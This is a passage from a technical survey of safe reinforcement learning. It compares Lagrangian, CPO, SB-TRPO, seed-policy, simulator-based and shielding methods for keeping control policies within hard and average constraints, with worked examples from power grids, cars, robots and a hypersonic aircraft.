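*Saute RL* (2022) had less success with the same correction, finding no significant difference from an ordinary Lagrangian method even after considerable tuning. Its measurements also show that a method with a lower average cost can have worse extreme episodes. On a task with a simulated car, the corrected method had an average cost of 13.7 per episode during training, against 16.7 for the ordinary one, but its worst 1% of episodes cost at least 83, against 64 for the ordinary method.

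Even a Lagrangian method that works perfectly permits violations up to its budget. If the budget is 10 and violations average less than that, the method lowers the penalty on violations, and the policy gets more reward by using the rest of the budget.

### A budget of zero

As the first section showed, a budget of zero is equivalent to a hard constraint. With $d = 0$, however, the rule for the price becomes

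$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,J_C(\pi_k)$$

With a zero budget, the penalty weight can never fall, because the cost cannot be negative. The last column of the table shows this for the same costs. A real policy would respond to the higher weight, which would slow the rise but not reverse it. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) concludes that the starting weight therefore matters a great deal. If it is too low, the policy behaves unsafely until the weight has risen enough. If it is too high, the policy may stay too cautious to do its task. Violations early in training also raise the weight permanently.

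In some problems, no finite penalty prevents every violation. Suppose a robot chooses a speed $v$ between 0 and 1, earns a reward of $v$, and has a collision with probability $v^2$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per collision, its expected reward is $v - \lambda v^2$. For any penalty above one half, the speed that maximises this is $1/(2\lambda)$ and the collision probability is $1/(4\lambda^2)$, which is above zero for every finite $\lambda$. A penalty of 5 gives a collision probability of 1%, and a penalty of 50 gives 0.01%.

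A standard guarantee does not cover this example. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) proves that a large enough fixed penalty in its method leads to a solution of the constrained problem. The proof assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the budget. No policy can meet this condition when the budget is zero. A finite penalty may still work, as any penalty above 10,000 did for the risky action, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

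### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the budget during training, instead of only the last one. Each update solves a small problem of its own:

$$\max_\pi \hat{J}_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{J}_C(\pi) \le d, \quad D(\pi,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

The hats mark estimates from data collected by the current policy $\pi_k$. These estimates become unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently, so $\delta$ limits how far the new policy's choices can differ from the old one's, as measured by $D$. The policies within this limit form the *trust region*. CPO recalculates the penalty weight at every update, so it doesn't rely on an outdated one.

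Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the budget, usually because an earlier estimate was wrong. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, ignoring reward and moving in the direction that reduces the estimated cost fastest. After either kind of step, it checks the new policy against the data and shortens the step if necessary.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far over budget one exact update can go:

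$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose the next action. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If every violation costs 1, the highest possible discounted total is 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.07. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, it still allows a discounted total 14 above the budget.

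In its first tests, CPO did much better than this worst case, keeping costs close to the limit while a Lagrangian method repeatedly overshot or undershot it. On the later Safety Gym tasks, however, Ray and colleagues, who included CPO co-author Achiam, found that CPO did worse than Lagrangian methods.

At a zero budget, the recovery step can also keep CPO from learning the best policy. Wagner and colleagues prove this with a two-state example, much like a robot choosing whether to enter a workshop. Inside, one action is dangerous and another safely earns reward. The best policy enters and always picks the safe action. An untrained policy sometimes picks the dangerous one, so entering adds to the cost, and CPO can never increase the probability of entering. If the robot starts out entering half the time, it can never earn more than half the best reward, even after it has learned which action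 is safe.

### Small rates and many decisions

Training may make a dangerous action rarer without ever eliminating it. Wagner and colleagues use a measure of difference that puts a new policy infinitely far from the old one if it gives zero probability to an action the old one sometimes took. A trust region limits this distance, so the probability can shrink at every update but never reaches zero.

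Whether a small remaining probability is acceptable depends on how often the controller acts. A grid controller that makes one decision every five minutes makes $12 \times 24 \times 365 = 105{,}120$ a year. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in a year is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{105{,}120} \approx 10\%$$

Ten such controllers would have a 65% chance of at least one violation among them. At the same rate per decision, a car that makes ten decisions a second would reach a 10% chance of a violation in just under three hours, and a robot that acts every 25 milliseconds would reach it in about 44 minutes. To bring the grid controller's yearly chance down to one in a thousand, its designers would need a rate of about one violation per hundred million decisions.

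These figures are the chances of a violation, and most violations of a voltage limit do not cause a blackout. The calculation also assumes that violations are independent. If they come in bursts, the same average rate produces fewer days with violations but more violations on each of those days.

### Rare violations leave little data

An algorithm learns to avoid violations by observing them, so it has fewer to learn from as it improves. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes this as the safety feedback becoming sparse.

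Suppose an algorithm updates its policy after every 20,000 steps, as in Wagner and colleagues' experiments. At a rate of one violation in a million steps, 98% of these batches contain no violation. The penalty for violations then stays the same, and the update optimizes reward alone. It may move the policy closer to danger without any sign of this in the data. Similarly, policies in Wagner and colleagues' experiments that had almost stopped leaving a safe area sometimes began to leave it again during training, because the update did not depend on how close they were to its edge.

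A training run of 20 million steps would contain about 20 violations at a rate of one per million steps, but most likely none at one per hundred million. On a real grid, 20 million five-minute decisions would take 190 years, so a grid controller has to get most of its experience from a simulator, which produces only the disasters its designers have modelled.

A graded cost gives the algorithm more to learn from than an all-or-nothing one. Achiam and colleagues added to the cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which helped constrained policy optimization (CPO) stay within its limit. But the model that made the prediction had to learn from past violations.

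### SB-TRPO

Wagner and colleagues try to solve the zero-budget problem directly. They require the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to be zero, and express this as an expected cost of zero so that standard methods can handle it. The requirement covers only the final policy. They assume that training happens in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm.

Their algorithm, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), avoids CPO's separate recovery step. At each update it calculates two steps within the trust region: $\Delta_c$, which reduces the cost most, and $\Delta_r$, which increases the reward most. It then blends them:

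$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c$$

It chooses the smallest $\mu$ that achieves a fixed fraction $\beta$ of the greatest possible cost reduction. Wagner and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.75. If $\Delta_c$ would lower the estimated cost by 4 and $\Delta_r$ would raise it by 2, the blend must lower it by at least 3. This requires $2(1-\mu) - 4\mu \le -3$, so the smallest $\mu$ is $5/6$, which leaves a weight of $1/6$ on the reward update $\Delta_r$.

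With $\beta = 1$, the exact version of this update is essentially CPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with $\beta$ below 1 and finitely many states and actions, the exact version approaches the lowest possible cost and, among the policies with that cost, the highest reward. For the practical version with neural networks, they prove only that a small enough step reduces the cost, and that it does not reduce the reward if lowering cost and raising reward do not conflict too strongly.

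One study compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. The ten others all had a violation budget of zero. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps, with five random starting points (seeds) per task. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation for six of the algorithms. The figure in brackets is the average reward, counting episodes with a violation as zero, and can be compared only within a column.

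| Algorithm | Car Circle | Hopper Velocity | Point Push | Point Goal | Car Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% (7.5) | 100% (860) | 79% (0.33) | 68% (1.6) | 66% (1.4) |
| CPO | 99% (0.96) | 100% (880) | 77% (−1.2) | 86% (−1.3) | 82% (−0.73) |
| C-TRPO, a variant of CPO | 97% (0.54) | 100% (4.2) | 83% (−1.4) | 88% (−2.2) | 89% (−1.9) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% (11) | 60% (72) | 78% (−0.49) | 79% (0.09) | 75% (0.23) |
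| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% (7.5) | 58% (510) | 59% (−0.29) | 47% (1.3) | 45% (1.2) |
| CUP | 75% (7.1) | 72% (1,000) | 67% (0.12) | 15% (0.95) | 15% (0.93) |

In Car Circle the robot has to circle without leaving a marked area, and in Hopper Velocity it has to keep to a speed limit. SB-TRPO almost eliminated violations on both and still did the task. No algorithm came close to perfect safety on the four Push and Goal tasks, which are harder because the robot has to move through a cluttered space. The highest safety rate was 93%, by CPO with a car pushing a box, and its reward was negative. CPO and C-TRPO were safer than SB-TRPO on the Goal tasks largely because they avoided the area where the hazards were.

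When an episode was unsafe, its cost was often high. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 18 per episode even though 68% of episodes had zero cost, so the other 32% must have averaged about 56.

Wagner and colleagues also gave four of the older algorithms a budget of 15. The table shows how the share of episodes without a violation changed on three tasks.

| Algorithm | Car Circle | Swimmer Velocity | Point Goal |
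|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 99% → 54% | 99% → 0.1% | 86% → 69% |
| C-TRPO | 97% → 69% | 97% → 0.9% | 88% → 66% |
| RCPO, a Lagrangian method | 90% → 61% | 67% → 0% | 85% → 71% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 44% | 33% → 0% | 79% → 82% |

On Swimmer Velocity, a policy could break the speed limit in almost every episode and still stay within its average budget. Wagner and colleagues write that on the easier tasks the larger budget made the algorithms less safe without much improving their reward. Their Car Circle figures contradict this for two algorithms, with the bracketed measure rising from 0.96 to 8.3 for CPO and from 0.54 to 11 for C-TRPO. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a budget of 15 almost matched SB-TRPO, with 66% of episodes free of violations and a reward of 1.2.

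SB-TRPO's advantage is clearest when the budget has to be zero, but even then its policies violated the constraint in about a third of episodes on the Goal tasks. Longer training might help, since on another task its safety and reward were still improving after more than twice as many steps. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to sparse costs and noisy estimates, which affect all the algorithms. They recommend extra safeguards in deployment. One such safeguard is a safety filter, which checks each action before the robot carries it out.

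### Where a limit on the average makes sense

Every movement uses energy and wears a robot's joints, so a robot could not move if the limit on either were zero. Wagner and colleagues accept limits on expected cost for such quantities, and Stooke and colleagues also use wear as an example. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) consider it natural to count cost over a whole trajectory in robot motion planning and resource allocation.

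In these cases the budget has a physical meaning. If a gearbox should last 1,000 working days, it can use up a thousandth of its life per day on average, and a hard day followed by an easy one does no extra harm. A collision budget has no such physical basis. Wagner and colleagues report that the amount of violation an algorithm needs to make progress ranges from well below 1 on the speed-limit tasks to about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks. A budget chosen to make learning work therefore reflects the task's difficulty and may have little to do with how much harm anyone would accept.

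Energy use can also need a hard limit. For example, a delivery robot with a 500 Wh battery that uses 400 Wh per trip on average may still run out on a cold day with a heavy load. If it stops on a pavement, someone can collect it, so it is reasonable to limit only its average use. A drone that runs out in the air will fall, so it must keep enough charge to land throughout every flight.

A limit on the average can work even for a voltage or a distance if it includes a safety margin, as Stooke and colleagues mention. A grid operator might let a controller leave an inner band of 0.97 to 1.03 per unit a few times a day, because each excursion uses up only a little of the margin and does no harm. This is safe only if something other than the limit on the average keeps the voltage inside the outer band, which it must never leave.

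## What must be known in advance to learn without any violation?

A program that must not violate a constraint even while it learns needs some information before its first action. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one harmless and one that destroys it, and nothing shows which is which. A program that presses the left button with probability $q$, and otherwise the right, destroys the machine with probability $q$ if the left button is the dangerous one and $1-q$ if the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, whatever the algorithm, because the program must choose before it has any data.

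Waiting does not guarantee safety, because waiting is also an action. A car at 20 m/s that receives no command keeps rolling, and a standing humanoid without motor torque falls over. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), stopping an experiment just before an unsafe state does not count as avoiding it. Every policy used in training must be able to keep the system safe indefinitely.

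Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the learner starts in a safe place. The learner also needs a basis for generalising from actions it has tried to those it hasn't. If the danger of one action were unrelated to the danger of similar ones, a thousand safe trials would not help predict whether the next untried action is safe. If an action can cause trouble several steps later, the learner also needs information about where its actions can lead.

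### A bend in the road

In an invented example, a car approaches a bend that may be icy. It either brakes or coasts at each of the first two steps, and the third step is the outcome.

```
STEP 1               STEP 2                        STEP 3

straight --brake-->  slow at the bend  --brake-->  stopped

--coast-->  round the bend

         --coast-->  fast, dry bend    --brake-->  round the bend

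--coast-->  OFF THE ROAD

             or -->  fast, icy bend    --brake-->  OFF THE ROAD

--coast-->  OFF THE ROAD
```

The safe actions are easiest to find by working backwards. At step 3, the only violation is being off the road. At step 2, a slow car may brake or coast and a fast car on a dry bend must brake, but a fast car on ice has no safe action, so that state is non-viable even though the car is still on the road. At step 1, the car must brake because coasting could lead to that state. This holds even if the bend is icy only one day in a thousand, because a hard constraint must hold in every possible state, however unlikely.

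Anyone with the whole graph can do this calculation. A learning program starts with only part of it.

### What Shi, Liang and Shroff assume

Shi and colleagues study a problem in which a program runs for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The program starts with the reward function, but not the transition probabilities or the cost function $c$. After each step it receives a noisy measurement of the cost.

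Let $S_h(s,a)$ be the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The action is unsafe if its worst possible outcome exceeds the limit:

$$\max_{s' \in S_h(s,a)} c_h(s,a,s') > \bar{c}$$

A state is unsafe if this is true of every action:

$$\min_{a}\;\max_{s' \in S_h(s,a)} c_h(s,a,s') > \bar{c}$$

Both definitions cover only the next step. The fast, icy bend is an unsafe state, but coasting on the straight is not an unsafe action, since nothing exceeds a limit during that step. The algorithm still has to exclude coasting because it may lead to an unsafe state later.

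To learn without any violation, the algorithm needs a *seed safe policy*, one already known to be safe before learning starts. Shi and colleagues describe this as a subgraph of all the states and actions that the policy could ever visit. For a car, the policy could be braking twice, which makes no progress but keeps the car on the road. The algorithm must also receive the cost of one transition at each step of this subgraph. Without a seed policy, it could not avoid unsafe states in the first episode. Shi and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because the policy can come from existing strategies or from trials with low reward. However, whoever runs those trials also needs a safe way to begin.

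The algorithm also needs the set $S_h(s,a)$ for every state and action, but not the probabilities. Shi and colleagues explain what happens if the set is wrong. If it includes ice on a road that never freezes, the car will never coast on the straight, which loses reward in every episode if coasting is the best choice. If it leaves out ice on a road that does freeze, the algorithm will treat coasting as safe and the car will eventually leave the road.

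A designer who wants a hard constraint also has to assume that gusts, load changes and sensor errors have a largest possible size. This rules out the bell curve that engineers often use to model disturbances, because a bell curve has no maximum. Under that model almost any next state is possible, so nearly every action has some tiny chance of exceeding the limit, and a hard constraint would forbid all such actions.

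Finally, Shi and colleagues assume that costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of each transition. This assumption lets them use a measurement in one place as evidence about another.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm, called LSVI-NEW, begins by exploring only inside the seed subgraph. After that, it repeats the same calculation before every episode. It first gives each transition a cautious cost:

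$$\tilde{c} = \text{estimated cost} + \beta \times \text{uncertainty}$$

Suppose the limit is 0.5. A transition with an estimated cost of 0.30 and an uncertainty term of 0.25 scores 0.55, so the algorithm forbids it. If later data change these figures to 0.31 and 0.15, the score drops to 0.46 and the algorithm allows it.

The algorithm then works backwards from the last step, as in the road example. It allows an action only if the cautious cost of every possible outcome is within the limit and it has already marked every possible next state as safe for the following step. By induction, an allowed action always leaves another allowed action after it.

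Among the allowed actions, the algorithm picks the one with the highest sum of estimated long-term reward and uncertainty bonuses. These bonuses cover uncertainty about the current step, later steps and the first step of the episode. Without them, caution would keep the algorithm near the seed policy forever. An action that is harmless in itself can stay forbidden until the algorithm has learned more about what follows, so the bonuses must also lead it to explore later steps.

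Shi and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-p$, no step of any episode violates the constraint. The designer chooses $p$, which limits the probability of any violation over the whole of training. The safety factor $\beta$ grows slowly as $p$ shrinks. Reducing $p$ from one in a hundred to one in a million multiplies $\beta$ by at most about 1.7, because $p$ enters only through the square root of a logarithm. But $p$ accounts only for bad luck in the measurements, not for a seed policy that was never safe or a next state missing from the list.

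### States that the learner never visits

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that a program can eventually get from any state to any other, a property called *ergodicity*. If this holds, the program can always recover from a mistake and try something else.

No algorithm can satisfy hard safety constraints in an ergodic system, where every state eventually leads to every other, including the unsafe ones. Shi and colleagues therefore had to replace a popular linear model with a related one in which some states can be unreachable.

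The usual proof also no longer works after this change. It compares the algorithm's estimate of each state's value with the true best value, but under a hard constraint the algorithm and the best safe policy may visit entirely different states, leaving nothing to compare. Shi and colleagues instead prove that, where the algorithm has not yet found a state on the best path, its estimate for a nearby safe state is at least as high as the best value.

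A learner never finds out what happens in situations it always avoids. A car that always brakes on the straight, for example, never learns how it handles a dry bend at speed. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) describes an "island" of safe states surrounded by unsafe ones. The best rewards may be on the island, but a program that never takes an unsafe step cannot reach it.

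### What a small margin costs

*Regret* is the total reward that the algorithm loses during training compared with the best safe policy. For LSVI-NEW it grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{d H^3 \sqrt{dK}}{\Delta_c}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many episodes double the total loss, so the average loss per episode halves. The safety margin $\Delta_c$ is

$$\Delta_c = \bar{c} - \bar{c}^{\,0} - \Delta_\phi$$

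where $\bar{c}^{\,0}$ is the highest known cost on the seed path and $\Delta_\phi$ allows for how much the cost can vary between possible outcomes of the same action. The margin is the room left for experiments once the seed policy and chance have taken their share. If it is zero, the bound is infinite.

Shi and colleagues also prove that, in a long enough training run, any safe algorithm loses at least

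$$\max\left\{\frac{dH\sqrt{K}}{16\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{H}{24\,\Delta_c^2}\right\}$$

The second term does not grow with the number of episodes, so it is a one-off loss of reward. It arises because it is hard to tell a safe cost from an unsafe one in noisy data, and halving the difference between them quadruples the measurements required. If each step earns at most 1, an episode earns at most $H$, so the loss can be expressed in whole episodes of reward. The table uses a limit of 0.5 and $\Delta_\phi = 0.1$.

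| Highest cost on the seed path | Margin $\Delta_c$ | Minimum loss, in full episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 17 |
| 0.39 | 0.01 | 417 |

The margin by which the seed policy satisfies the constraint matters. An operator who already runs close to the limit has a safe policy but a poor one to learn from.

The paper's title calls the algorithm near-optimal, which is true of how the upper bound grows with $K$, but that bound is still about $H^2\sqrt{d}$ times the lower bound. For a voltage controller with 48 half-hour steps a day, $H^2$ alone is 2,304.

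Low regret also requires two assumptions that safety doesn't. One is *star convexity*, which roughly means that every blend between the seed action and any other action is also available. The bend example doesn't satisfy this because the car has only two actions. It would need every strength of braking in between, so that it could ease off gradually and measure as it went. The other assumption is that similar actions have similar rewards and consequences. Otherwise the algorithm could get very close to the best action and still earn far less reward.

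### Exploring outwards from known ground

Turchetta and colleagues had solved an easier version in 2016. Their learner has an exact map of where each action leads, with no chance involved, and lacks only the safety of each place. It assumes that safety changes gradually. If $l(s')$ is a cautious estimate of safety at a place $s'$, and safety changes by at most $L$ per metre, then a place $s$ is safe when

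$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two places and $h$ the required level. With a value of 10 at the current spot, a maximum change of 2 per metre and a required level of 4, everything within 3 m is safe. The learner can go to the edge of that circle, measure again and extend it.

A safe place must also be *reachable* by a safe path and *returnable*, meaning that a safe path leads back. Returnability is stricter than viability. A rover at the bottom of a crater that it cannot climb out of is in a viable state, because it can stay there forever without violating any constraint, but it can no longer explore.

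The experiment used a 120 by 70 metre patch of real Martian terrain, with a crater that the simulated rover could enter but not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the researchers set the limit at 25° as a precaution. In 525 rounds, the full method explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. A version that didn't require a way back quickly got stuck. Another version required a way back but ignored the slope limit, and it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. However, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower safety margins than their theorem requires, because the proven ones made the rover too cautious. The result therefore supports the idea, but the theorem doesn't guarantee safety with the margins they used.

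Wachi and colleagues added reward to this set-up. Their program sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain, then makes two plans, one treating all uncertain states as safe and the other as unsafe. Learning more is worthwhile where the two plans differ greatly in value. In a simple grid world, the program earned 77% of the reward available with full knowledge, compared with 70% for the earlier method. It explored 7% of the states, compared with 11% for the earlier method.

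They exclude hazards such as rocks and cliffs, where safety changes abruptly. Safety in a power grid also changes abruptly at relay thresholds, which can't be detected from safe readings just below them.

Amani and colleagues simplified the problem differently, by assuming that only actions can be unsafe. Every state then has a safe action, which the program is given, and each step can be treated separately. This assumption excludes the icy bend. The program does not need the exact cost of the safe action, but without it must repeat that action between $16\log K/g^2$ and $64\log K/g^2$ times to estimate the cost, where $K$ is the number of episodes and $g$ is the distance between the cost and the limit. With a million episodes and a distance of 0.1, that is between 22,000 and 88,000 repetitions.

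### Learning from a limited number of mistakes

With less knowledge, the realistic aim is to limit the number of violations. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show that a program that starts with a strictly safe policy can, with high probability, keep within a constraint on expected cost throughout training. If such a policy exists but the program doesn't have it, the total excess stays below a fixed bound however long training lasts. Single violations can still occur in both cases.

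A program that isn't given the list of possible next states may also violate constraints while discovering it. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023), each discovery can lead to violations in one episode, and a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps has at most $S^2AH$ discoveries. For 100 states, 5 actions and 48 steps, that means violations in up to 2.4 million episodes. The algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) explores aggressively, and its violations grow with the square root of the number of episodes.

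Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, assume no prior knowledge at all and accept that some damage is then unavoidable. Their simplest case is a row of slot machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. The program tries them and permanently drops any machine at the first sign of damage. If machine $i$ causes damage with probability $\mu_i$, the expected number of times the program uses an unsafe machine is at most

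$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\mu_i}$$

With three unsafe machines and damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, the sum of the reciprocals is $2 + 10 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}012$, almost all of it from the machine that causes damage least often. Actual damage occurs at most three times, once per machine.

Delayed damage makes the search longer. For a full sequence of decisions, the expected number of unsafe choices is at most

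$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log(|S||A|+1)$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and $L$ is now the longest delay before an unsafe action shows its effect. Castellano and colleagues admit that the bound is loose. With 100 states, 5 actions, $\rho = 0.01$ and a delay of 10 steps, it comes to 3.4 million.

The program eventually finds the non-viable states. *Assured RL* (2020) explains that a state counts as unsafe once every action in it has proved unsafe, and that earlier steps leading to it can then be ruled out in the same way. This is the same backward calculation as on the road, except that the program learns from damage rather than from a map. The car would have to leave the road on ice twice, once after braking and once after coasting, before the program could rule out coasting on the straight. That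 may be acceptable for a toy car, but nobody would accept it for a person in the road or a national grid. The proof also assumes that the program can try any action in any state on demand, which is easy in a simulator and impossible on a real system.

### Who could supply the knowledge

In power grids, the existing operating rules are the obvious seed policy. Amani and colleagues suggest using a company's current strategy as the known safe action. The N-1 criterion already requires operators to consider the state that would follow each possible single failure, which gives them a partial list of next states. Before the Iberian blackout, the operators' list lacked the states that followed the first trips because it left out the relays inside power plants. An algorithm with the same list would have had the same gap, even with a proof of safety. The Spanish rules also gave some generators no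 voltage margin, so an algorithm following them would have had little room to experiment.

A car's seed policy could be to drive slowly enough to stop within the visible road. The car's own next states follow from physics, but those of other people are a matter of judgement. The RSS rules make assumptions about them, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. The choice of that limit determines what goes into $S_h(s,a)$.

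Standing still is usually a good seed policy for a robot arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid has no equally simple option. A humanoid's next state also depends on things its policy may not observe, such as motor temperature and wear.

Zhao and colleagues list what existing methods assume to keep every training step safe. These assumptions include exact equations of motion, a digital twin, a limit on how abruptly the system can change, and a default safe policy.

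Equations of motion can replace much of the experience a program would otherwise need. Rastgoftar (2026, *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*) starts from a model of a hypersonic aircraft with limits on quantities such as heating and structural load. Before any learning, a computer divides the possible flight conditions into a finite set of cells and deletes every action that breaks a hard limit. It then deletes actions that lead to a cell with no actions left, and repeats this until nothing changes. The program learns using only the remaining actions. The safety guarantee applies to the cells of the model, so on a real aircraft it is only as reliable as the model and the division into cells.

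### Moving the violations into a simulator

A program can crash a simulated car a million times without hurting anyone, and the policy it learns can serve as a seed policy for a real car. But that policy is known to be safe only in the simulator.

Suppose a simulator gives a car braking of 8 m/s². At 20 m/s with a half-second delay, the car stops in 35 m, and a policy trained to use the road efficiently will learn to leave about that much distance. On a wet road with braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 50 m, so a policy that never crashed in simulation may hit the first obstacle it meets in the rain.

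Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, deal with this by assuming a limit on the error. If $\mu_0(s,a)$ is the next state that the simulator predicts and $u(s,a)$ the largest possible error, the real system $f$ is one of the models that satisfy

$$|f(s,a) - \mu_0(s,a)| \le u(s,a)$$

The seed policy must meet the constraint in all of them. In the braking example, a designer who knows only that the car brakes at between 5 and 8 m/s² must leave 50 m everywhere. Data from real driving then narrows the range. If the data show that the car always achieves at least 7 m/s², the distance falls to 39 m.

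During this learning, the new policy controls the real system as long as a pessimistic forecast of the total cost stays within the budget. The forecast is the cost so far plus the expected cost of taking the next action and then returning to the seed policy. If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 3, an action with an expected further cost of 5 goes ahead, because the forecast is 8. If the expected further cost is 8, the forecast is 11 and the seed policy takes over. Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode's policy meets the constraint with high probability, but the constraint applies to expected cost. Their analysis excludes a budget of zero because it requires the best policy to stay strictly below the budget. It also models disturbances with a bell curve, so it could not guarantee a hard constraint even if a zero budget were allowed.

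Safety then depends entirely on $u$. If the road is covered in ice and the car brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 110 m to stop, and a policy that is safe for every deceleration from 5 to 8 m/s² gives no protection. More simulation cannot reveal the mistake, because the same people built the simulator and set the error limit, and they overlooked the same conditions in both.

Someone has to measure the error on the real system, preferably where a violation does no harm. Car makers can test brakes on an empty track, but grid operators cannot test a collapse on a live network. Measuring can also damage robots. The two humanoids that broke during the work of Gao and colleagues were collecting data on how reality differed from the simulator.

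## How can each action be checked before it is carried out?

A policy may output an unsafe action at any time, so many designers put a *safety filter* between the policy and the machine. The filter uses a model to predict where the action would lead. If the predicted outcome is safe, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise the filter substitutes another one. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) distinguishes action projection, which picks the nearest safe action, from action replacement, which hands over to a backup controller. Either works with any learning algorithm, because the filter does not depend on how the policy produced the action.

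*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives the conditions for lasting safety. The system must start in a state from which the backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely, and the filter must reject every action that fails its check. A correct check passes only actions that lead to another such state, so the backup controller can always take over safely. These states are usually only part of the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some controller could keep the system safe indefinitely. If a car's backup controller can only brake in its lane, the filter treats some states as unsafe even though swerving would avoid a crash.

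### Shields built from a finite model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues calculate the safe actions in advance from a simplified model with a finite number of states. They call the result a *shield*. In their example, a learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank to save heating energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

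The calculation treats the problem as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst possible flows. It works backwards, as on the icy road, and removes every state from which the opponent can force a violation. The game for the tank has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. At 94, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second with no outflow would bring the level to 100. A valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open up to 97 litres, because it can close a second later. The shield must therefore track the valve's recent history as well as the water level.

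A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or correct the policy's choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation under some behaviour that the model of the environment allows.

The number of states limits the method. Dividing each voltage in the 14-bus network into ten levels would give $10^{14}$ combinations, so a designer has to leave out whatever does not affect safety.

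The hypersonic aircraft in Rastgoftar's study has four state variables: altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. The study divides their range into about 10,000 cells, and its 20 actions combine five angles of attack with four throttle settings. The hard limits include a minimum speed of Mach 4, below which the model's engine produces no thrust. An aircraft climbing steeply at just above Mach 4 may satisfy every limit and still lose speed at full throttle. A filter that checked only the next step could let the policy fly the aircraft into a state where it can no longer avoid breaking a limit. The repeated pruning described in the previous section prevents this.

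The calculation tests each cell at one representative point, so other points in the same cell may behave differently. The training procedure still includes a reset after a hard-limit violation, which would be unnecessary if the cells matched the aircraft exactly. In the published simulation, the aircraft started with its flight-path angle outside the normal range and recovered without breaking a hard limit. One simulated flight is weak evidence of how a real aircraft would behave, and Rastgoftar leaves uncertainty to future work.

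### Projection onto a linear limit

Generator set points and motor torques can take any value in a range, so a filter can correct them by a small amount. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) does this for limits that are roughly linear in the action:

$$\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a \le C$$

Here $\bar c(s)$ is the value of the limited quantity before the action, $g(s)$ describes how strongly each part of the action changes it, and $C$ is the limit. The nearest action that satisfies the limit is

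$$a_{\text{safe}} = a - \left[\frac{\bar c + g^\top a - C}{g^\top g}\right]_+ g$$

Suppose a bus voltage is 1.04 per unit and its limit is 1.05. The bus voltage rises by 0.6 times any increase in generator 1's set point and 0.2 times any increase in generator 2's, so $g = (0.6, 0.2)$. The policy proposes raising both set points by 0.02, which would bring the bus to 1.056, or 0.006 over the limit. Since $g^\top g$ is 0.4, the filter subtracts $0.006/0.4 = 0.015$ times $g$ from the proposed increases. They become 0.011 and 0.017, which bring the bus to 1.05. The filter reduces generator 1's increase more because that generator has more effect on the voltage.

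The correction takes only a few multiplications, and a training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the proposed action would affect the corrected one. But the formula handles only one limit at a time, so lowering a set point to protect one bus may push another bus's voltage below 0.95.

The check also covers only the next step. In *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning in Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) warn that a system with only a one-step guarantee can end up in states where no action is safe.

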